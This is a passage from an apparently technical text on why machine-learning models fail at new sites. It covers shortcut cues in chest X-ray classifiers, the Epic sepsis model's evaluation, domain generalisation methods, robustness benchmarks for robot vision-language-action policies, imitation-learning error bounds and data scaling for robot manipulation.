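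Each model's score is its AUC, the same pairwise ranking score that the Robin team used for picks. A model trained on NIH images scored 0.750 on new NIH patients and 0.695 at Mount Sinai. A model trained at Mount Sinai scored 0.802 there and 0.717 at NIH. A model trained on images from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new patients from the combined pool, but only 0.815 in Indiana.

The combined model's AUC of 0.931 is suspicious because the model scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on the NIH patients alone. Most of the difference comes from how AUC is calculated. It measures how often the model ranks an image with pneumonia above one without. About 91% of the pneumonia images in the pool came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the others came from NIH. So in roughly 73% of the pairs, the image with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the one without is from NIH, and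 knowing the hospital is enough to rank them correctly. In another 25%, both images come from the same hospital, and a guess is right half the time. Ranking by hospital alone should therefore score about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues got 0.861 when they tried it on their test set.

A network trained to identify the hospital each image came from was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai test images. To check whether the pneumonia models used this information, the team built artificial training sets with equal numbers of patients from the two hospitals and varied only how common pneumonia was at each. When the rates were equal, the model did about as well in Indiana as on the internal test. When pneumonia was about ten times as common at one hospital, the internal test score rose, but the improvement didn't carry over to Indiana.

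This experiment is the best evidence that the shortcut contributed to the gap, because it changed one thing at a time. The Indiana results are otherwise imprecise, since only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia. The 95% confidence interval around 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885. Neither single-hospital model did significantly worse in Indiana than at its own hospital. Adding a second site to the training data made the internal test more misleading, because the difference between the sites was a useful cue.

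### The Epic sepsis model, from 2018 to 2026

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis from the hospital's records, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. When outside researchers tested the model at their own hospitals, its AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*).

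Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest that one reason for the poor results is that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the order is a shortcut like the surgeon's ink. Using it raises the model's score on past records but adds little warning for the doctor who wrote the order.

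Epic released a second version in 2022, with a different type of model that each hospital can fine-tune on data from its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 visits to four health systems, all of which had fine-tuned the new one. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 for the new version from its own tests at three sites. In the independent test it scored 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92, so this time the results were close to or above Epic's figures. The original version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients, and the new one scored higher at every site.

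Most of the patients the model flagged didn't have sepsis, even though it ranked patients well. When the researchers set the alert threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. On a scale of 0 to 100, the threshold ranged from 14 at the University of Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, the model would have caught less than 60% of its sepsis cases, even though both sites nominally had the same product.

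As of August 2025, Epic reported that 95 healthcare organisations, with 731 hospitals, used the second version in real time. More than 100 organisations were still using the first.

### How much of the failure is in the scoring

Some apparent failures at new sites may come from the evaluation and not from the model, possibly because the sites label their data differently. In the X-ray study, human curators labelled the Indiana images, while NIH and Mount Sinai used two different text-processing programs to extract diagnoses from radiologists' reports. Differences in labels can lower or raise a model's score at a new site. *Deep learning for classification of pediatric chest radiographs by WHO’s standardized methodology* reports a model that scored 5–11% higher on outside images than on its own test set, which its authors attribute to the outside set having more images on which the human readers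 agreed.

The unit of scoring can matter just as much. Suppose a robot picks up a parcel on 80% of attempts and gets up to three attempts at each parcel. If the attempts are independent, it picks up 99.2% of parcels, so a supplier who counts parcels would report a much higher success rate than a customer who counts attempts.

Tuttle and colleagues found a gap of this kind when they tested the second version of the sepsis model, without local fine-tuning, on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. When they scored each stay once, the AUC was 0.86. This method uses the highest risk score in the eight hours before onset for patients who developed sepsis, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. When they instead scored the predictions hour by hour, checking each time whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the average AUC was 0.62. The first method gave about six false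 alerts for every true one, and the second gave about 24.

The per-stay score makes the model look better than it is, partly because it ignores false alerts that come long before a patient's sepsis begins. Patients without sepsis also had less time to trigger a false alert, since their median stay was under five hours, compared with almost seven days for those with sepsis. When the researchers simulated a common hospital practice of muting alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUC fell to 0.53, close to guessing. They suggest this happened because early false alerts muted later correct ones.

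The objection has some force, because changing the scoring method moved the AUC by 0.24 with the model and patients held fixed, which is more than the 0.19 gap between the original version's best and worst sites in the four-system study. AUCs from studies that score differently shouldn't be compared. The original version's early reputation may also be partly due to the labels used, since Wong and colleagues mention that its developers compared it against outcomes that were not clinical diagnoses of sepsis.

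Differences in scoring can't explain all the variation, because Wong and colleagues used one definition of sepsis and one scoring method throughout, and the original version's results still varied widely between sites. Some of that variation may reflect the patients, since ranking them is easier where most are plainly well. Comparing the two versions avoids this problem because both scored the same patients. The original did worse at every site, which points to a weakness in the original model. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from local fine-tuning, because the model's design changed at the same time. The Boston result of 0.86 without fine-tuning suggests that much of the improvement came from the redesign, although the hospitals and the exact scoring rules differed.

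In the Boston study, the conventional evaluation also overstated the model's performance in use. A customer who suspects the scoring is wrong therefore has no reason to assume that the true performance is higher.

### What an average leaves out

The Boston data also show how an overall score can hide weaker performance in a subgroup. The AUC per stay was 0.86 overall but 0.75 for patients over 69, who accounted for 550 of the 1,049 sepsis cases. About a third of the older patients without sepsis triggered an alert. As in the pooled X-ray test, the overall AUC is higher partly because the disease is more common in some groups than in others. Sepsis was ten times as common in patients over 69 as in those under 34, so a model can raise its overall AUC simply by ranking older patients above younger ones.

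Averages can also hide a failing component. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença, 2026) surveys object detectors, which find and name the objects in an image. Many detectors first propose regions that might contain an object and then classify each region. If the first stage misses an object, improving the classifier cannot recover it. Similarly, if a sorting robot's network for outlining parcels misses black bags on B's dark belt, the component that scores picks never receives them, and that component's success rate may not fall.

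A more informative test deliberately changes one thing. The installer could photograph the same 200 parcels on a blue belt and on a grey one, and count how often the sorter's choice of chute changes. Any change is an error, so the installer doesn't need to know which chute is right. D'Amour and colleagues recommend designing stress tests around the requirements of each application. They also found that performance on one stress test is often a poor predictor of performance on another, so a sorter that passes the belt test may still fail under B's lighting. Stress tests also cover only the cues that someone thought of in advance, and the X-ray networks could identify a hospital from details that no radiologist would have listed.

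### Special training methods against ordinary training

Developers with data from several sites can try to train a model that ignores whatever differs between them. Researchers call this domain generalisation when the developers have no data from the site where they will use the model. One family of methods penalises differences between training sites in the statistics of the model's internal features. Another method, invariant risk minimisation, looks for features for which the same final classifier is best at every training site. If a blue belt means north at one warehouse and south at another, belt colour doesn't meet this requirement, but the printed address does. The method needs data from at least two warehouses because it works by comparing them.

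*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared eight such methods with ordinary training on the pooled data from all the training sites. The study used seven image datasets, trained 45,900 networks, and gave every method the same search over its settings. It also compared three ways of choosing the best settings, because a method that needs data from the new site for tuning isn't usable before the model moves there.

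| Data used to choose the settings | Ordinary training, average accuracy | Best special method, average accuracy | Coloured digits: ordinary training | Coloured digits: invariant risk minimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out data from the training sites | 67.0% | 67.2% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training site left out in turn | 63.8% | 64.7% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Data from the test site | 68.9% | 69.4% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

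No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average. The dataset closest to the belt problem is the coloured digits, a set of handwritten numerals in which colour is a misleading cue. Invariant risk minimisation beat ordinary training on this dataset by almost 12 points, but only when settings were chosen using data from the test site. The advantage disappeared when settings were chosen using held-out data from the training sites, presumably because the colour shortcut still works on that data, so models that use it score well.

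Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz show that many earlier claims of progress rested on weak baselines, but they don't claim that the special methods can't work. Their ordinary training used a larger network than most earlier studies and randomly altered the training images, including their colours. They note that rival methods might also improve with similar care.

WILDS is a benchmark of ten datasets with distribution shifts taken from real applications. One of its tasks is to detect tumours in tissue images from a hospital that supplied no training images. Zhang (2021), in *Adaptation Based Approaches to Distribution Shift Problems*, reports that three methods designed for distribution shift improved on ordinary training on only one dataset, of online comments, and even there they performed worse than on familiar data. On the image tasks, the best method varied from one dataset to the next.

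*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) offers an explanation for these disappointing results. Minimising a penalty and the training error together can leave the training error higher than necessary, which hurts the model at old and new sites alike. The paper instead proposes minimising the penalty only among models that fit the training data as well as possible. In the warehouse where every address is legible, this could select the address reader, which fits A's data perfectly without using the belt. It wouldn't help with smudged addresses, because the best-fitting model there uses the belt and the constraint would rule out any model that didn't.

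Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also question whether the problem is always worth solving in this form. In one of their datasets, a model trained on other kinds of picture, such as photographs, has to recognise cartoons. They point out that the easiest practical solution would be to collect a small labelled set of cartoons.

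## New cameras, objects and rooms: how robot policies break

Robot policies can learn shortcuts just as image classifiers do, and they also have to turn what they see into movement. A sorter that recognises a parcel correctly still fails if the suction cup lands two centimetres too far left. Researchers have measured these failures mainly in simulation, where they can change the camera or the lighting while keeping everything else the same.

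### From images and an instruction to motion

Shen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LoopVLA*, write a typical vision-language-action model as two functions. At step $t$ the robot has an instruction $\ell$ and an observation $o_t$, which contains one image from each camera:

$$h_t = \mathrm{VLM}(o_t, \ell), \qquad (a_{t+1}, \dots, a_{t+c}) = \pi_\theta(h_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is the numbers that the vision-language model passes to the action decoder $\pi_\theta$, which outputs the next $c$ actions, called an action chunk. For a single arm, an action is often seven numbers: three to move the hand, three to rotate it and one for the gripper. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk, takes new pictures and repeats.

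Models differ mainly in how they produce actions. OpenVLA, an open model with about seven billion parameters, divides the range of each number in an action into 256 intervals and predicts an interval as if it were a word. If the range covered 10 cm of movement, each interval would be about 0.4 mm wide. Its successor, OpenVLA-OFT, outputs continuous values for a whole chunk of actions at once. π0 generates continuous movements with a separate, smaller network and also takes the arm's current joint positions as input.

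Moving a camera changes the relation between a parcel's place in the image and its place on the belt. Neither function takes the camera's position as an explicit input, so the model's weights encode the old camera's geometry. An engineer can't correct this by entering the new position, but may be able to by recalibrating the visual part from a single demonstration. New lighting changes the pixel values but not where anything is, so it causes errors only if the visual features also change. The action decoder may fail on an unfamiliar object, such as warehouse B's plastic bags, even if the vision-language model recognises it.

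### Changing one condition at a time

LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks, such as putting a can of soup in a basket. Many policies succeed on more than 90% of them, but the test scenes closely resemble the training scenes. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on altered versions of these tasks in *LIBERO-Plus*. They moved the outside camera, changed the arm's starting pose, reworded the instruction, varied the light, replaced the textures of the tabletop and walls, degraded the image with blur or fog, and rearranged the objects or added new ones. The table gives each model's success rate on the original tasks and its drop, in percentage points, under each change.

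| Model | Original success (%) | Camera | Arm start | Wording | Light | Background | Image noise | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 75.4 | 72.4 | 49.7 | 72.1 | 51.2 | 57.2 | 44.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 37.4 | 59.9 | 15.6 | 11.3 | 4.7 | 20.4 | 20.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 78.5 | 51.6 | 22.1 | 27.1 | 2.8 | 43.9 | 23.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all task groups | 97.6 | 39.7 | 67.0 | 14.0 | 6.0 | 14.0 | 21.3 | 24.4 |
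| π0 | 94.2 | 78.4 | 87.6 | 33.2 | 14.6 | 15.7 | 14.8 | 23.8 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 19.1 | 60.7 | 22.2 | 12.5 | 17.8 | 9.7 | 15.2 |
| NORA | 87.9 | 83.9 | 46.8 | 20.9 | 56.9 | 37.4 | 70.3 | 24.0 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 78.8 | 48.9 | 34.9 | 49.7 | 64.6 | 66.9 | 39.7 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 90.9 | 44.9 | 23.4 | 36.1 | 15.2 | 69.9 | 60.9 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 39.2 | 60.8 | 17.4 | 9.6 | 7.1 | 23.7 | 21.0 |

Moving the camera lowered the models' average score by 62 points, changing the arm's starting pose lowered it by 60, and changing the background lowered it by 23. These drops depend on how large the researchers made each change. Some changes doubled the camera's distance or moved it 15° to 75° around the scene, though the paper describes its changes as modest. The averages therefore give little indication of the effect of a small shift, such as a camera bracket slipping by two degrees.

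Comparing models under the same change is more informative. OpenVLA-OFT uses both a camera on the robot's wrist and an outside camera. Removing the wrist camera from the design roughly doubled the drop in success caused by moving the outside camera. The wrist camera travels with the arm, so moving the outside camera doesn't change its view. When Fei and colleagues replaced the outside image with a black frame, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded between 43% and 67% of the time. When they made every image black, success fell almost to zero.

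Several models coped well with extra objects on the table but did much worse when the target object had moved. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised positions. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), another benchmark built on the same tasks, reports that some policies still made the usual grasping motion after the target object had disappeared, although it cautions that such examples don't prove memorisation.

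The small effect of rewording is also misleading. When OpenVLA-OFT received no instruction, its success on one group of tasks hardly changed. When the instruction named tomato sauce instead of soup, success fell almost to zero, and the arm usually reached for the original object. This is the underspecification problem again, presumably because the scene alone identified the task during training. A sorter trained this way at warehouse A might ignore even a clearly worded instruction to take fragile parcels to the staffed bench.

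*Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026) compared ACT, a small model trained from scratch, with π0.5, a large pretrained successor to π0. The benchmark has 28 simulated tasks for one or two robot arms and 19 kinds of change. The researchers trained each model on 100 unaltered demonstrations per task. Visual changes lowered ACT's success by about 29% on average, but π0.5's by 8% on one-armed tasks and 10% on two-armed ones. The researchers suspect that pretraining and a much larger visual encoder explain the difference.

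However, π0.5 succeeded less often on the unaltered tasks, at 21.2% with one arm and 12.6% with two, compared with 29.2% and 44.5% for ACT. A customer who compared only the drops would choose the model that completes fewer tasks. Rewording the instructions had almost no effect on ACT, which probably doesn't use them, but lowered π0.5's success by 19% to 24%.

Some failures have little to do with appearance. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), seven models kept between 50% and 65% of their normal success on average across a range of disturbances. They kept 33% when part of the view was blocked, which was the most damaging disturbance, 48% when their actions were delayed, and 78% when a distracting object was added. A slower control computer at warehouse B could therefore do more harm than clutter on the belt.

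### Training on 20,000 varied trajectories

To test whether more varied training helps, Fei and colleagues replayed LIBERO's recorded actions in altered scenes and kept the runs that still succeeded. They then fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on the resulting set of more than 20,000 trajectories (recorded sequences of states and actions). Its success rate rose from 67.9% to 79.6% on the altered tasks overall, and from 55.6% to 92.8% under camera changes. The best of the other models, π0-FAST, succeeded 65.1% of the time under camera changes.

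The training and test camera angles differed by only 5°, so the camera result shows that a policy can handle new views close to those it trained on. Success from a changed starting pose rose much less, from 21.7% to 30.3%. The training set contained no examples of that change, and replaying old actions in new scenery adds new images but no new movements.

The gain also failed to carry over to another benchmark. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* tested 17 policies on 22 kinds of change made before a task begins. A version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on the LIBERO-Plus data averaged 59.2% success, compared with 59.3% for a comparable version without that data. On changes to the camera and image quality, the version with the extra data did worse, at 45.0% against 49.7%. The comparison covers only eight tasks, so small differences mean little, but an improvement as large as the original one should have been visible.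 Newer policies also did worse under the benchmark's changes. MolmoAct2 had the best average, but its success rate fell from 97.2% without the changes to 71.2% with them.

### Passing each test and failing the combination

Warehouse B has a different camera, different lighting and different goods. Suppose an installer tests the sorter on 100 parcels, once with only the new camera and once with only the new lighting, and ten parcels fail each time. If the same ten fail both tests, 90 parcels pass both, but if no parcel fails twice, only 80 do. Each test has a 90% success rate in either case, so the rates alone don't show how many parcels pass both.

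Combining the changes can also alter individual results. Suppose 80 of 100 parcels passed both separate tests. With both changes in place, 12 of those 80 fail and 10 of the other 20 succeed. Overall success is 78%, close to the 80% the separate tests suggested, but 22 parcels had a different outcome.

*Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (Sawada and Kasahara, 2026) found this pattern in six robot policies. It tested each policy from 400 fixed starting configurations under six changes, first separately and then all at once. In the most affected condition, 34.5% of the configurations had a different outcome in the combined test than the single-change tests implied. Up to 29.0% differed even in conditions where the gains and losses cancelled out statistically. For the policy VLA-JEPA under mild changes, 75% of the failures in the combined test came from configurations that had passed every single-change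 test.

Some of these reversals may be due to chance. Rerunning the policies that use randomness gave similar overall success rates, but so would rerunning a policy that succeeded purely at random. The study also qualifies an earlier result from Fei and colleagues, who tested OpenVLA-OFT under pairs of changes and found that success consistently fell further than multiplying the separate losses would predict. Such an aggregate result can hide cases in which one change offsets another.

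*VLA-GAUGE* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models under three harsher combinations of changes, scoring how much of their normal performance remained, with 100 meaning no loss. The average score was 16.5 when errors in the executed movements were combined with a changed starting pose. It fell to 8.5 under a combination that included movement errors, larger target objects, a shifted image and a change in the camera's vertical position, and to 2.9 under one with eight changes, including lighting and blocked views. The researchers chose these combinations because they badly hurt the performance of two reference models without reducing both to zero, so the scores describe difficult cases and not a typical new site.

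The same study found that training on combined changes helped more than training on single ones. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 11,250 trajectories with variations of the four-change combination, and its score on held-out scenes rose by 31.8 points. Fine-tuning on the larger LIBERO-Plus dataset of single changes raised it by 10.9 points. The first dataset had an advantage because it targeted the combination used in the test, but an installer who knows what will change at warehouse B has the same advantage.

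### What simulation can and cannot show

A simulator can repeat exactly the same scene with one thing changed, which is almost impossible on a real belt. It can also run enough trials to measure small effects. Morgan and colleagues ran 200 trials for each combination of task and change, and could finish a large evaluation in under half a day.

To check their simulator, they trained ACT for five tasks on a real arm and tested it under seven conditions, with 20 trials per task and condition. Simulated success accounted for about half of the variation in real success ($R^2 = 0.49$). Part of the mismatch is sampling noise, because a success rate near 50% measured from 20 trials has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. When they expressed each result relative to success under normal conditions, simulation and reality differed by 12.3 points on average. This suggests that simulation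 is better at estimating how much a change hurts performance than at predicting the actual success rate, although the check covered only one policy.

Colosseum V2 simulates only rigid objects and leaves out much of the detail of contact, such as uncertain friction and surfaces that alternately stick and slip. A rigid-body simulator could therefore show that warehouse B's camera angle causes the sorter to make mistakes, but not whether a half-empty plastic bag will hold its seal under suction. Simulated scenes also contain only the variation that someone programmed, which is one reason to run trials in real homes as well.

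### Why one mistake leads to another

A robot arm's movements determine what its cameras see next, so a mistake affects the images that follow, whereas a classifier's mistake on one parcel has no effect on the next picture. Suppose the sorter's arm drifts a centimetre from the paths operators followed in the demonstrations. The next image shows the arm somewhere it never was in the training data, so the next action is less reliable and the arm may drift further. The policy's own actions cause this distribution shift, which can happen even at warehouse A. Researchers call the result compounding error.

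*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) bounds the damage for a policy trained to copy demonstrations. Suppose a task lasts $T$ steps and each step has a cost between 0 and 1, where 1 is the worst. Let $\epsilon_t$ be the probability that the learned policy $\hat\pi$ chooses a different action from the demonstrator $\pi^*$ in the states that the demonstrator reaches at step $t$, and let $\epsilon$ be the average of $\epsilon_t$ over the task.

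Until its first deviation, the learned policy has done exactly what the demonstrator would have done, so it is still in a state that the demonstrator reaches. The probability that the first deviation occurs at step $t$ is therefore at most $\epsilon_t$. From then on the policy may be in states absent from the demonstrations, and the proof assumes the worst, a cost of 1 for that step and every later one. There are $T-t+1$ such steps. If $J$ is the expected total cost, then

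$$J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi^*) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t \;=\; T^2\epsilon$$

For a fixed error rate per step, the bound grows with the square of the task's length, because in a longer task the policy has more chances to make a mistake and each mistake can disrupt more later steps.

Suppose the policy has a 0.1% chance of error at each step of a 500-step task. This length is realistic, since the LIBERO tasks that Sawada and Kasahara used have time limits of 220 to 520 steps. The chance of no mistake at all is $0.999^{500}$, or about 61%. The robot would lose 107 steps on average if every mistake ruined the rest of the run, but half a step if each mistake affected only the step on which it happened. The bound allows a loss of up to 250 steps. Doubling the task to 1,000 steps lowers the chance of a perfect run to 37% and raises the average loss to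 368 steps if every mistake ruins the rest of the run.

Moving to a new site makes this worse by raising the error rate. If the new camera at warehouse B increased the error rate per step from 0.1% to 0.5%, the chance of a perfect 500-step run would fall from 61% to 8%. A test that compared single actions with a demonstrator's would still show 99.5% agreement, so the problem would be easy to miss.

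Real robots can recover from some mistakes, but in the benchmarks many policies seem to do so poorly. In LIBERO-Plus, changing only the arm's starting pose, which may put it in a position the demonstrations don't cover, lowered the models' scores by 45 to 88 points. When Xiao and colleagues added errors only to the executed movements, two models kept between 30% and 91% of their performance, depending on the setting.

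### Collecting corrections where the robot goes wrong

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation), a way to collect the missing data, in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Developers first train a policy on ordinary demonstrations and let it run. An expert then labels the states the policy reached with the action the expert would have taken there. The developers add these labeled states to the dataset, retrain on everything collected so far, and repeat.

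The training data now include the states that the robot's own mistakes lead to, which changes the bound. Let $\epsilon_t$ be the probability that the policy disagrees with the expert in states the policy itself reaches, and let $\epsilon$ be its average. Suppose that one wrong action, followed by expert control for the rest of the task, adds at most $u$ to the total cost.

Let $J_t$ be the expected cost when the learned policy controls the first $t$ steps and the expert controls the rest. Then $J_0$ is the expert's cost and $J_T$ is the learned policy's. The situations behind $J_{t-1}$ and $J_t$ differ only in who acts at step $t$. This matters only if the two disagree, which has probability $\epsilon_t$, and then it adds at most $u$. Adding up the differences gives

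$$J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi^*) \;=\; \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(J_t - J_{t-1}\big) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} u\,\epsilon_t \;=\; uT\epsilon$$

If an expert could repair any mistake in five steps, the bound for the 500-step task with 0.1% error would be 2.5 steps instead of 250. But if a bag falls behind the belt where no arm can reach it, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is $T^2\epsilon$ again.

Repeated retraining is also necessary because each new policy reaches somewhat different states. Ross and colleagues prove that after enough rounds, at least one policy's error on the states it reaches is close to the lowest error any single policy could achieve on all the collected data. In a car-racing game, a policy trained only on a person's normal driving didn't improve with more laps, because the laps were all similar and contained few recoveries from mistakes. With DAgger, the car stopped falling off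 the track after 15 rounds.

The procedure is hard to carry out with a sorting robot, because the robot has to make mistakes on real parcels and an operator has to either judge the right movement for an arm they aren't controlling or take over the controls.

### Whether longer tasks must be harder to imitate

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) argues that ordinary imitation need not do as badly as the quadratic bound suggests. The bound treats the error per step as fixed. But if the same network acts at every step, a longer demonstration gives it more examples to learn from, so the error per step may fall as tasks get longer.

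A simplified version of their argument assumes a finite set of $N$ possible policies, one of which is the demonstrator's, and actions that either match exactly or don't. Consider a policy that would deviate from the demonstrator somewhere in a fraction $\rho$ of all runs. The probability that it matches $n$ complete demonstrations anyway is $(1-\rho)^n$, which is at most $e^{-\rho n}$. It follows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy that matches all $n$ demonstrations satisfies

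$$\rho \;\le\; \frac{\log(N/\delta)}{n}$$

The length of the task doesn't appear in this formula. With a million possible policies, 1,000 demonstrations and $\delta = 0.05$, the chance of any deviation during a run is at most 1.7%, whether the run lasts 50 steps or 5,000. If the task either succeeds or fails as a whole, the expected loss doesn't grow with its length. If each step adds its own loss, the expected total grows in proportion to $T$, not $T^2$. The paper extends this reasoning to neural networks trained with a standard loss function, and shows that collecting corrections can't improve on the result without further assumptions about the task or the policies.

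The argument relies on exact matches, which are impossible when actions are continuous. A learned arm movement is always slightly off, perhaps by a tenth of a millimetre, and it matters whether that error shrinks or grows. If it grew by 1% per step, it would reach 14 mm after 500 steps, and at 2% it would pass a metre.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that such exponential growth in error is sometimes unavoidable. It can occur even if the demonstrator moves smoothly and the physical system is stable, meaning that small disturbances die out by themselves. Demonstrations that stay close to one path don't show how to return to it, so a policy can match them almost perfectly and still steer further away after a small deviation. The theorem covers the hardest cases, so it does not imply that every robot will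 behave this way.

This result applies only to policies that respond smoothly and without randomness to the current state alone. Policies can avoid the exponential growth in error by committing to a chunk of several actions, as OpenVLA-OFT and π0 do, or by choosing between movements at random in a way that depends strongly on the state. That may partly explain why these designs work well in practice. Demonstrations spread widely enough around the usual path can also prevent the exponential growth. Operators at warehouse B could provide some of this spread by starting the arm in awkward positions and steering it back, instead of waiting for the robot to get there by mistake.

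## Training broadly enough to need no adaptation

One response to these failures is to train a policy on so many warehouses, cameras and products that the robot works zero-shot in warehouse B. The case for this approach depends on four claims: warehouse B resembles some mixture of the training conditions, success at new sites rises predictably as developers add variety, developers can afford that variety, and the resulting success rate is high enough for a customer to use the robot. There is good evidence that variety improves success at new sites, but much weaker evidence that the improvement is large enough for customers.

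### When a new site is a mixture of old ones

Suppose developers train on $K$ sites, and $p_k(x)$ is how often the situation $x$ occurs at site $k$. A new site is a mixture of these if

$$q(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k\,p_k(x), \qquad \alpha_k \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k = 1$$

If the right answer for each situation is the same everywhere, the model's expected loss at the new site is the same weighted average of its losses $R_k(f)$ at the training sites:

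$$R_q(f) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k\,R_k(f) \;\le\; \max_k R_k(f)$$

A sorter with error rates of 2%, 3% and 6% at three warehouses would therefore have an error rate of at most 6% at any site whose data is a mixture of theirs. The installer doesn't need to know the proportions.

Real sites rarely fit this description. Suppose one training warehouse has a tilted camera and handles only boxes, while another has an overhead camera and handles many bags. No mixture of the two contains a bag seen by a tilted camera. Ten camera positions, ten kinds of lighting and ten types of product make 1,000 combinations, so collecting them all soon becomes impractical. Broad training can cover them only if the model recombines things it learned separately, which researchers call compositional generalisation. Simulated tests give reason to doubt that models will do this, since retraining on the varied LIBERO-Plus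 scenes helped with nearby camera angles but didn't carry over to another benchmark.

Varied training data also can't reveal warehouse B's rule about fragile parcels, but it may produce a model that follows such a rule once somebody states it. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *π0.7*, using the latest π model from the American start-up Physical Intelligence. In the training data, robots clearing a table put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. When the researchers asked for the opposite, π0.7 completed much more of the task than π0.5 or the intermediate model π0.6.

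### Variety from a simulator

Domain randomisation creates variety without visiting new sites. Developers train the policy in a simulator and change its settings from run to run, such as friction, the weight of objects, colours, lighting and the position of the camera. If $\xi$ stands for all these settings and $J(\pi,\xi)$ is the expected cost of running policy $\pi$ under them, training looks for the policy with the lowest average cost over a chosen distribution $P$:

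$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim P}\big[J(\pi,\xi)\big]$$

Developers hope that the real world will behave like one more draw from $P$. It may fall outside the ranges if they are too narrow, but if they are too wide, the policy may learn an overcautious compromise or fail to learn at all.

OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) automated the choice of ranges for the simulation settings. Training began with one fixed simulation, and the program widened each setting's range when the policy performed well at the edge of that range. Ordinary software worked out which faces to turn, and the learned policy moved the fingers. On the real hand, the policy succeeded in 60% of attempts at scrambles that needed 15 face rotations and 20% of attempts at the hardest scrambles, which needed 26. The hand could also keep manipulating the cube while wearing a rubber glove or with two fingers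 tied together, although the simulations included neither.

Developers still use the method for robot movement. *Introducing Helix 02* describes a controller for the whole body of a humanoid robot. Figure, a Californian company, trained the controller on over 1,000 hours of human motion data and by trial and error in more than 200,000 parallel simulations. The method suits balance because a simulator can vary the relevant physics, such as weight and friction. It is less suited to handling soft bags, because rigid-body simulators don't model how the bags deform.

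### How success grows with places and objects

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of variety in training data on real robots, using over 40,000 demonstrations and more than 15,000 trials. People recorded the demonstrations with a hand-held gripper that was easy to carry from place to place. One task was to pour water from a bottle into a mug and put the bottle on a coaster. Another was to pick up a computer mouse and set it on its mat, facing forward. The researchers tested each policy only on objects or in places absent from its training data. Testers gave up to three points for each step of a task, and the researchers rescaled the total to a score $S$ between 0 and 1.

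For the main experiment, they visited 32 places, used a different object in each, and trained policies on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or all 32 of these pairs. The gap between the score and perfection shrank roughly as a power of the number of pairs $N$:

$$1 - S \approx b\,N^{-\gamma}$$

For the mouse task, the fitted curve predicts that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 pairs. A policy trained on 32 pairs scored about 0.93. These figures imply that $\gamma$ is roughly 0.5, so halving the remaining gap takes about four times as many pairs. The prediction extrapolates far beyond the six points used to fit the curve, and the researchers left testing it to future work. The formula also assumes that the gap can shrink to zero. If some errors persist no matter how many places the developers visit, a score of 0.99 may take far more than 1,191 pairs or be impossible.

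Repeating demonstrations with the same object in the same place stopped helping after about 50. Performance levelled off at about 400 demonstrations in total with 8 object-place pairs, 800 with 16 and 1,600 with 32. A team with time for 1,600 demonstrations would therefore do better to record 50 in each of 32 places than 200 in each of eight. Using several objects in each place helped when there were few places, but made little difference once there were 16. For a parcel sorter, this suggests that a few dozen demonstrations from each of many warehouses would help more than thousands of extra ones from warehouse A.

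Lin and colleagues then applied the method of 32 pairs and 50 demonstrations per pair to two new tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger. Four people collected the data in an afternoon. The table shows how often policies completed each of the four tasks in eight new places, with two new objects in each place.

| Task | Average success | Standard deviation between places |
|---|---|---|
| Pouring water | 85.0% | 19.4 points |
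| Arranging a mouse | 92.5% | 9.7 points |
| Folding a towel | 87.5% | 17.1 points |
| Unplugging a charger | 90.0% | 14.1 points |

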